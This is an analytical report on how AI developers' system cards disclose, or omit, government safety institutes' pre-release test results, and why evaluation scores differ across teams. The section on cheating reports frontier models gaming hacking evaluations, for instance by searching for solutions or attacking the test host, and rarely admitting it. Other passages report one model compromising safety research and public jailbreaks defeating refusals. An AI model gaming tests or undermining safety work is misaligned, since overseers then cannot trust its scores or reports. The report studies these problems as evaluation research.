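The published accounts of the 2024 joint tests do not specify whether a developer may review what an institute publishes. The companies' survey answers provide limited evidence, because they cover outside testers in general and governments may have negotiated different terms.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers work under a non-disclosure agreement before a model's release and need the company's approval to publish what they found in that period. After release, they can publish without approval if they rerun their tests on the version customers use. Anthropic lets testers publish after it reviews their text and possibly removes parts of it.

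OpenAI described two procedures for including a tester's findings in the card. It may summarise the findings and have the tester check the summary for factual errors, or it may print excerpts that both sides have agreed. Either way, OpenAI decides what goes in. If these terms also cover UK AISI, even the passages in the GPT-5.5 card that begin "UK AISI judges" contain only what OpenAI was willing to print. Letting the institute correct the facts makes an outright error less likely but doesn't prevent OpenAI from leaving out an awkward result.

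Anthropic also tries to reproduce outside testers' findings. For Sonnet 4.5, the testers sent summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic compared these with its own investigations of the early snapshots and the final model. This is a useful check on the testers' work, but it also means that a finding may have gone through Anthropic's own analysis before readers see it.

The GPT-5.5 card does not give the length of testers' access, but the survey includes a figure for an earlier model, GPT-5. The longest continuous access that any outside tester had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. The survey does not name the tester. OpenAI had already put the model into broad use inside the company by the time outside testing finished.

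New laws will probably not change the wording of system cards much. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments under their own safety frameworks, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. The Future of Life Institute lists similar provisions in New York and Illinois laws. On its face, SB 53 requires the developer's own results and an account of who else took part. A sentence like the one in Anthropic's June 2024 card might well satisfy the part about outside evaluators.

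Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give independent evaluators enough time and information, as well as the model versions with the fewest safeguards. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for evaluators and couldn't find any.

### Whether readers can check what the cards contain

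*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how often developers give the details readers need to interpret a test score, such as the number of questions and how human experts would have done. It assessed every chemical and biological benchmark in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a checklist called STREAM. The checklist has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Two of the researchers usually scored each benchmark separately, and then all three settled the differences. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

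Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one of the three reports, but the best single benchmark met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

The missing details could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. When the test's makers ran the harder version, in which the model must find all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared it with human experts and found that it beat them on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of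 one test.

All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None of the developers gave sample questions or fully described how they had prompted and equipped the model. None said clearly what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk.

The lack of a stated cut-off is the omission that matters most for comparing a developer with an institute, because without one no government result can contradict the developer outright. OpenAI has since published cut-off scores for several of its own biology tests in the GPT-5.5 card, such as 50% on a task of telling working proteins from non-working ones. It gave none for the tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran.

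The study has limits. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own idea of good reporting. They chose some of the most detailed reports of their time and looked only at the developers' benchmarks in one field. STREAM doesn't cover hacking tests or expert probing of the kind that government testers do.

Its questions are still useful for reading the government passages. OpenAI said which versions CAISI used in its biology test and which older model it compared them with, but not how many tasks there were, how they were scored or how human experts would have done. For UK AISI's hacking tests, OpenAI gave error margins and computing limits, and the number of attempts for the main exercise, but it didn't say how many tasks the percentages cover.

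Simula compared a later card, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers didn't test the models, which Anthropic had by then shut down for all users under the American directive of June 2026. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the company doesn't offer to customers. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data, but found that Anthropic had stopped reporting some details of such leaks.

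A government institute is one of the few outside bodies that could check results like these, since a developer can give it the same settings. However, Simula cites UK AISI on a different matter, its finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research in the institute's tests. Simula gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and a rise from 1% to 7% would call for a different response from a rise from 10% to 70%.

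Simula objected to how Anthropic presented this result and other safety setbacks, which it had disclosed, but quietly, beneath what the researchers called "a reassuring headline". They considered this the clearest case of the card making the model look better than the evidence did. That is a judgement about tone, and another reader might disagree. It also points to a weakness in any scale of disclosure, including the one used here, because such a scale counts a number the same whether it appears in a summary on the first page or deep in a long document.

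The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covered eight companies in 2025 and nine in 2026. A panel of seven outside experts grades them in six areas, one of which, risk assessment, includes testing by outsiders before release. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in that area, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first, partly for the variety of its outside testers. The experts grade each area as a whole and weigh the indicators as they see fit, so no company has a separate grade for its work with governments. The grades also depend on the companies' honesty, because the Future of Life Institute cannot verify their claims and assumes that official reports are true.

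### Reasons for brevity

Developers rarely explain what they leave out. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI called its section on hacking safeguards a public summary of a longer internal report, which included details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information attackers could use. In the survey, OpenAI said that testers need approval, for confidentiality reasons, to publish pre-release findings.

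Reed and colleagues also guessed at further reasons for leaving this information out. A company may think that its methods for drawing out a model's abilities are commercially valuable. It may fear that published test questions will end up in the training data of future models, which would spoil the test. Or it may never have thought of including the information. They proposed that developers publish one sample question with the dangerous parts removed, and show the full details to an independent body that could publicly vouch for them. The government institutes are obvious candidates because they already see many of these details, but they would have to publish something themselves.

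The security argument doesn't justify leaving out the name of a tester, the dates of a test or the number of tasks. SecureBio's passage in the GPT-5.5 card shows how much a developer can publish, even about biology. It names two of the tests and describes where the model did well and where its refusals made the results hard to interpret. It ends with SecureBio's view that the model's potential to help experts plan remains "a critical biosecurity consideration". None of this would help anyone build a weapon. CAISI's scenarios, which it devised with other government agencies, may be more sensitive than SecureBio's tests, which could explain part of the difference in what OpenAI published. OpenAI didn't say so, and it gave no reason for publishing one institute's hacking scores and not the other's.

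## Why two tests of the same model can give different results

Two competent teams can test the same model in good faith and get results many points apart, as three government institutes did in late 2024 on a test of school mathematics. When developers leave out the number of tasks, the prompts or the computing limit, their scores are hard to compare with anyone else's.

### The joint pilot exercise

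In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of Singapore, the UK and the US each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose public tests on which leading models already scored near the maximum, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than the model, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Their specialists met weekly, and each team recorded its settings.

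One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and the Singaporean and American teams used the same eight examples. The Singaporean team still got a score of 89.9%, while the British team got 94.8% and the American team 96.4%.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two settings. One was output parsing, the way the test software picks the final answer out of the model's text. The other was the limit on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the right answer gets no credit if the software can't find it or if the model reaches the token limit before stating it. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Judging by the totals, the set-up caused about six in ten of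 the wrong answers in Singapore's first run.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for a second test, SQuAD2.0. This test includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
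| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. Both scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, while the British one is closer to what the model does with a plain request.

The institutes concluded that small differences in method can have large effects. They discussed deciding on methods before a test, including how to report negative results, and found it useful to report the range of scores that different prompts produce. They could explain the GSM8K gap only because they had each other's code and transcripts. Someone comparing a system card with an institute's report usually has neither. A hacking test that runs for hours also has many more settings than a set of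 word problems.

### Checkpoints and refusals

A later checkpoint usually scores higher because the developer has trained it further. After UK AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. An institute that tests an early checkpoint therefore tends to report less ability than a developer that tests the final one. The early checkpoint can score higher, however, if late training makes the model more cautious.

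Refusals lower ability scores because the scoring software records them as failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, mainly ones that involved working out what a compiled program does. The testers got around this by trying again, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A team that ran each task once would have recorded some of those refusals as lack of skill. Such cases are easy to miss in the total scores. UK AISI's staff found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems, when they reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

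Switching off the filters around a model can raise its test scores. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes disabled these filters on the American comparison models to measure the most those models could do. Anyone who ran the same tasks on the public versions would probably get lower scores.

### Prompts, tools and computing budget

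Better prompts and tools raise scores, as the SQuAD2.0 results show. Developers have an advantage here, since they know their own model and have had it for longer. UK AISI didn't tailor its methods to the open-weight models it tested in 2026, and it thinks this slightly lowered the models' scores.

The computing budget can matter much more. Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt, and a higher cap raises the score or leaves it about the same. Until late 2025 the cap rarely made much difference in hacking tests, because models got stuck early. UK AISI then worked with Irregular, the company that also tests models for OpenAI, to see whether this still held. Each ran some of its private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual, and UK AISI's was 50 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so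 of UK AISI's tasks, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved. An average attempt cost only about $10, but a reliable estimate requires several attempts at each of many tasks.

UK AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI paper, reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is especially rough, because the longest task in the suite that UK AISI described in May 2026 would take an expert 12 hours, but the horizon clearly increased. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest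 tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Outside hacking, the effect of a larger token budget varies. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. Raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A tenfold increase added about as much on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the researchers used only 12 of the problems and the gain differed widely between models. Scores on a medical benchmark hardly changed.

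In software engineering, the gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of roughly one point or less beyond the largest budgets already in common use. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

UK AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million cap for tracking progress over time, because without it the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate their horizons. The institute says the capped figures understate what the models can do, so a developer could report a longer horizon with a larger budget without contradicting them.

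### Scoring rules and the number of attempts

The same model gets a higher result under more generous scoring rules. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps but finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts. A developer could report the average and an institute the number of completed attacks, and both would be correct.

Letting a model answer more than once has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9 points over the first answer without feedback, and 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong. A real user often doesn't know which of several answers is right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

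With few attempts, chance can raise or lower a score. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do a task but not to estimate its success rate precisely, which matters for the later comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. More attempts reduce the noise, but they also raise the score if a single success counts as solving the task. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five, so two teams could report 20% and 67% for the same ability.

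Results can also differ when a test has few tasks. UK AISI bases its longest time horizons on six tasks of eight hours or more, and it has timed human experts on those tasks only a few times.

### Cheating

A model can also get the right answer without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples from UK AISI's hacking tests include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the computer that runs the test. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

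The institute had a second AI model read the full record of each attempt and flag cheating. Its staff refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and compared its flags with cases they had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cheating, so the rates below are minimums. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 attempts per model, and the rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

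| Model | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the more capable models didn't cheat more often. Asking them afterwards was of little use, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

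These figures count attempts to cheat, most of which may have failed, but CAISI has published figures for successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the centre's old test logs with a similar tool, and people then checked each success. Cheating produced the solution in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and in 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In CVE-Bench, the model is supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, for instance to make a server stop responding. Some models instead flooded the server with data until it went down, and the scoring software accepted this.

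Cheating raises a model's score if the testers count the result, and teams can differ on whether to count it. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any ability score. They know of no successful cheating in the published results, but they can't rule out cheating they missed. A developer that relied on automatic scoring alone could get a higher score for the same behaviour.

### A score without a budget or a cheating rule

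Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but gives neither the token limit nor its policy on cheating. A tight limit would make 40% too low, and undetected cheating would make it too high, so the reader can't tell whether the model's real ability is above or below that figure. If an institute then reports 55% on the same tasks, a higher token limit might explain the whole difference.

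For hacking scores, leaving out the budget is probably a more serious omission than leaving out cheating. The budget can change a time horizon severalfold, while successful cheating affected less than 5% of CAISI's logs even on CVE-Bench. But those logs came from older models, and cheating may matter more now. UK AISI reports that it significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research nonprofit.

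The budget matters most when a developer cites a low score as evidence that its model is below a capability threshold. UK AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A developer that stopped at 2 million could honestly report that the model is weak. The institute therefore wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time.

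### When agreement proves less than it seems to

Two teams can also agree because they made the same mistake, which can easily happen with public benchmarks. US AISI (2024) used Cybench to test o1, and CAISI has continued to use it. Many of the exercises come from old competitions, and people have posted the solutions online. CAISI found GPT-5 and o3 looking them up. If a developer and an institute both ran Cybench with internet access and neither read the transcripts, both could report the same inflated score. A model that recognises a well-known test may also behave unusually well in both teams' tests.

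Shared prompts have a similar effect. In the pilot exercise, the Singaporean and American teams used the same worked examples for GSM8K and ended up 0.2 points apart, while the British score remained more than a point lower. The network didn't explain the remaining gap, but the different examples may be part of the reason. If all three teams had used the same examples, their closer agreement would have revealed less about how the model does with other prompts.

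The number of organisations involved can also overstate the number of independent results. Two governments' institutes ran one set of tests together for the Kimi K3 assessment, so it counts as one result. OpenAI lists Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI as separate outside testers of GPT-5.5's hacking ability. Irregular also works with UK AISI, though that doesn't mean they used the same tasks. If all three had used the same tasks, three matching results would be little more evidence than one.

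Agreement between a government test and a developer's test would be weakest as evidence if the developer had supplied the questions. If government testers had tried only the requests listed in Anthropic's content rules, they could have confirmed that its models follow those rules, but they would have learned nothing about dangers the rules leave out.

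## The 2024 joint reports beside the cards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published two joint technical reports, the first on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second on o1. Newer systems overtook both models long ago, and the scores don't indicate what a model could do in 2026. But the institutes described their tasks, methods and error margins at length, so readers can still compare their findings with the developers' claims one at a time.

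In the report on Claude, the two institutes shared results from parallel tests of a model for the first time, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Each institute ran its own tests and helped the other improve its methods and interpret its results. The figures come from these tests, not from a developer.

The table shows each model's score beside the highest score among the comparison models the institute ran on the same test. The comparison models were GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early release of o1) and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes added the upgraded Sonnet in December.

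| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model, November | o1 | Best other model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tasks (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
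| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A hacking task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI's non-expert tasks suit someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a software engineer. Its apprentice tasks suit someone with one to three years in the field. In the machine-learning test, the model has to make another AI model more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the model matched the best human result.

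### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: biology and hacking

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the upgraded model, names both institutes but gives none of their results, which puts it at the second-lowest grade on the disclosure scale above. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards, the next level of protection in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and explained this in one paragraph without scores from its tests for dangerous abilities.

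US AISI and UK AISI did not say whether the model was safe or should be released, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted that conclusion. Readers can compare their results only with Anthropic's narrower statements about how the model had changed.

In biology, Anthropic tested what the model knew about weapons and whether it helped non-experts with related tasks. It reported improvement in both knowledge and skills. US AISI tested practical laboratory research with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set. The makers of LAB-Bench had recorded PhD-level experts' results on the same questions. The experts could use software for two of the five groups of questions, so US AISI gave the model a programming tool with packages for analysing DNA.

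With this tool, the model did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables in research papers but did clearly worse at planning molecular cloning (copying pieces of DNA), troubleshooting laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. Without the tool, its score on sequences fell well below the experts'. US AISI therefore added to Anthropic's account by showing that a test of the model alone could miss what it can do with ordinary software.

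The two accounts seem to differ on whether the model had improved. NIST summarised the model's biology performance as comparable to that of the other models, including its predecessor. But Anthropic had measured knowledge relevant to weapons, which US AISI's questions did not cover. UK AISI may have tested that knowledge, but only the American biology results are public.

The institutes' hacking tests confirmed Anthropic's modest claim that the upgraded model had improved on "certain types" of capture-the-flag challenge. UK AISI also found that progress varied by type of task. On 17 non-expert tasks that involved exploiting a software flaw, the upgraded model solved 82% and its predecessor 59%. The two models did about equally well at finding flaws and at working within operating systems. On the public tasks, US AISI found no difference larger than the measurement error between the upgraded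 model and the best comparison models.

The gaps in the table also amount to very few tasks. UK AISI had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks against four. The American set had 40 tasks, so 32.5% against 35% means 13 against 14.

About two-thirds of UK AISI's tasks were private, which makes its agreement with Anthropic more convincing. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, possibly because it had seen some public solutions in training, but UK AISI had too few tasks to be sure.

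UK AISI also tested how much human help the model needed on three tasks it had failed alone, which Anthropic didn't describe in the addendum. People gave the model hints or corrected its work. It often understood part of the problem but couldn't carry out the solution. In one case the testers supplied the right strategy and a partly written program, and the model still failed to produce a working attack. This kind of test is more informative than a solve rate because a real attacker would probably work alongside the model. The results fit Anthropic's judgement that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, but three tasks are too few to settle the matter.

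### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: software and AI development

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), claimed "particularly significant gains in coding". According to the addendum, the upgraded model solved 49.0% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, up from 33.4% for its predecessor. On Anthropic's internal coding test, the upgraded model scored 78% and its predecessor 64%. Anthropic also treated skill in software engineering as an early sign that a model might be able to act dangerously on its own.

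The institutes also found gains, but smaller ones. In US AISI's machine-learning test, the upgraded model had the highest average on six of nine tasks, but its overall lead over the earlier Sonnet was not statistically significant. UK AISI found a gain of two percentage points in software engineering, compared with nearly 16 on SWE-bench Verified.

UK AISI measured only a small gain largely because of one task, in which the model had to build a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. The upgraded model succeeded in 20% of attempts and its predecessor in 50%. UK AISI gave every kind of task equal weight, so this one, with 20 samples, counted as much as another with 1,000. Without it, the upgraded model would have averaged about 75% and its predecessor about 66%, a gain of nine points. UK AISI also acknowledged that it had run some tasks fewer times than it intended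 and might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

The institutes confirmed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved at software work, but by less than Anthropic's figures suggest. Their results also fit Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of the ASL-3 level for autonomy. It succeeded in only 5% of attempts at UK AISI's machine-learning tasks, which take an expert one to six hours.

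### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: safeguards

The institutes added most on safeguards, because Anthropic had published no figures for jailbreaks. Its addendum reports how the model handled harmful requests made without them. In a collection of real conversations, the model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic requests and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, compared with 96.4% and 11.0% for its predecessor. Anthropic's testers also tried the model in six languages and found slightly less harm overall than before.

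US AISI tried variants of public jailbreaks and got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had written for the earlier Sonnet, without adapting it. The attack worked less often on the first try than it had on the earlier model but still succeeded with most requests. A second, very simple attack worked when the model was acting as an agent. UK AISI also checked whether its attacks made the model less capable, as some jailbreaks do, and found almost no loss on a set of difficult science questions. It concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

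Both institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness. The institutes tested only the model's built-in refusals, not the other measures a company can take against misuse, and they weren't trying to decide which requests a model should refuse.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's addendum, which had not claimed that the model could resist jailbreaks. They also don't undermine the company's decision about ASL-3, because Anthropic had based it on the model not being capable enough to need stronger safeguards, rather than on the existing ones working. That argument depends heavily on the capability tests being right, since the institutes had shown that refusals would not make up for a mistake in them.

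### An alarmed reading of the Sonnet report

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the biology and safeguard results together "a terrible combination". It argued that a model able to match experts at manipulating DNA sequences could help someone engineer a pathogen, and that public jailbreaks would get past its refusals. The group wrote that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall. It asked Congress to at least give US AISI formal legal authority.

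The biology results are weaker than this reading suggests. The model beat experts on one of five groups of questions, with the help of software, and did worse on three. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model could sometimes reach the right answer by ruling out the others. US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons and wrote that studies of people working in a laboratory would be a better guide to real-world effects.

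The two results are also harder to combine than the Center assumed. Some of UK AISI's jailbreak requests concerned chemical and biological weapons, but on these it graded only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate. The published tests therefore don't show whether a model that agrees to help with a weapon would also get the science right, which would make it more dangerous.

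The comparison with a recall is also flawed because a product is normally recalled for failing to meet a standard, and the institutes had set none for the model. They also considered the same weakness common, so their findings give no reason to single out Anthropic's product.

The Center's point about the short testing period was stronger. The institutes themselves expected users to find better ways around the safeguards. The Center's modest request to Congress also doesn't depend on the alarming interpretation, because a government needs longer tests than these to find out whether such a model is dangerous.

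### o1: hacking

In one sentence of the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged the institutes' tests, "conducted on a version of the o1 model", and said they were "not included in this report".

OpenAI rated o1 as medium risk overall in the card. It rated the model medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and autonomy. It had given o1-preview the same ratings. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI could release a model rated medium or below.

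The institutes' conclusion was narrower. In NIST's summary, o1 was largely on a par with the comparison models but had some additional ability in cryptography. Like OpenAI's unchanged ratings, this suggests that o1 was not a large step beyond o1-preview. It doesn't show that o1 was low-risk, since the comparison models could be dangerous too.

Of the results in the two reports, those on hacking come closest to contradicting a developer's system card. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks, with 12 attempts at each. It solved 46% of those at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. The scores for o1-preview were 50%, 25% and 16%, and OpenAI attributed most of the difference to o1-preview being better at following instructions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ranked the models in the opposite order, with o1 solving 45% of the American tasks and o1-preview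 35%.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. Both sets included problems from professional competitions, but OpenAI left out any that a model could solve by copying textbook examples. The American set included some that a human team had solved within minutes. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. The institutes also tested an early version of o1, without all the safeguards of the public release, while OpenAI tested a near-final one.

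The American lead was also fairly small. The error margins overlap, and part of o1's score came from three cryptography tasks that no other model solved. It solved one of them on every attempt, another on three attempts out of ten, and the third only once. These results show that o1 has a new skill, but they don't contradict OpenAI's low rating, because that rating depended on whether o1 made it much easier to exploit flaws in real systems, which neither set of puzzles measures directly.

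UK AISI's results were closer to OpenAI's. It found that o1 performed as well as the best comparison models or slightly worse, within the margin of error. It also raised a concern about an ability that solve rates don't measure. In earlier tests, o1-preview could warn users when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise them how to avoid this. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same but did not report testing this. It declined to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities because the testing period was short. OpenAI likewise described its own tests as a lower bound.

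The overview of the o1 report's hacking chapter gives o1's score on the British apprentice-level tasks as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's summary give 36%, the figure in the table. The upgraded Sonnet's score on these tasks rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, although both reports name the same October release. The number of tasks had dropped from 14 to 13. Five successes out of 14 is 36% and six out of 13 is 46%, so one extra success and one fewer task could explain the rise.

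### o1: biology

OpenAI and US AISI came closest to running the same test in biology, where both used ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions in which the model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. US AISI kept the multiple-choice format. OpenAI had the model write its own answers, which is harder, and recruited 19 scientists with PhDs for comparison. In both tests o1 did worse than human experts. These results are only partly independent, because the teams compared the model with different groups of experts but used the same questions.

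US AISI also added to what OpenAI had published. With the help of software, o1 came close to the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On cloning, o1 matched them when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer, though there were only 33 questions. When US AISI made some of the sequence questions free-response, scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379, so exact marking made it look less capable than it was.

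OpenAI gave o1 a medium rating in this area because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It based the rating partly on experts' reviews of the model's written advice. The reviewers judged answers from a version without safety training more accurate than human experts' answers 75% of the time. This does not conflict with US AISI's results, because a model can give persuasive and largely correct advice and still do worse than experts on narrow laboratory questions.

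OpenAI also stated that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so would still require practical laboratory skills. US AISI published nothing that could confirm or contradict this. The institute was still uncertain how o1's abilities in biology translated into real-world risk, and again called for studies of people doing laboratory work.

### o1: software, autonomy and the areas left out

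o1 did no better than the comparison models in software and AI development, and did clearly worse on some tests. It trailed the upgraded Sonnet by 17 percentage points in software engineering and succeeded in only 2% of attempts at UK AISI's machine-learning tasks, the same rate as Sonnet. These results support OpenAI's low rating for autonomy.

That support is weak, because the version of o1 the institutes tested had trouble using tools. METR, whose results OpenAI included in the card, had similar trouble with another early version. With a simple set-up, o1 did worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the set-up, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR thought that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used a tool incorrectly.

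The American machine-learning test shows how much a test's rules can affect scores. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in November. In December it was one of the comparison models, and the best of those scored 49%, so its score fell by at least eight points. Between the two reports, US AISI had raised the message limit per attempt from 60 to 100 but limited the time for running tools to two hours. The new time limit may explain the drop. Comparing o1's 48% with Sonnet's earlier 57% would wrongly suggest that o1 was far behind.

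The institutes did not test persuasion, which OpenAI had rated medium, or knowledge of nuclear weapons. They also did not test safeguards, which had produced their most striking findings a month earlier, so the joint report has no government results to compare with the jailbreak results in OpenAI's card. OpenAI called the o1 family its most robust models to date, based on its own jailbreak tests. But the card also includes results from Gray Swan, a company that let outsiders attack the model. About 6% of their attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the higher rate to o1's longer and more detailed answers once an attack had worked.

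## Hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In December 2024, the best model in the joint tests solved fewer than half of UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By April 2026, the newest models solved most of its expert-level tasks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on 23 April. UK AISI tested both models before release, and CAISI tested GPT-5.5.

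### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the main reason was the model's skill at hacking, though the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic's summary of the risks it assessed under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Government testers could therefore check Anthropic's description of the model's hacking ability, but not a decision about a threshold under the policy.

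The standard tests in the system card were nearly too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 of the Cybench exercises ten times each, and the model solved them every time. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In another test, it had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into attacks that ran the model's own code. It succeeded far more often than Opus 4.6, but nearly every success used the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such attacks.

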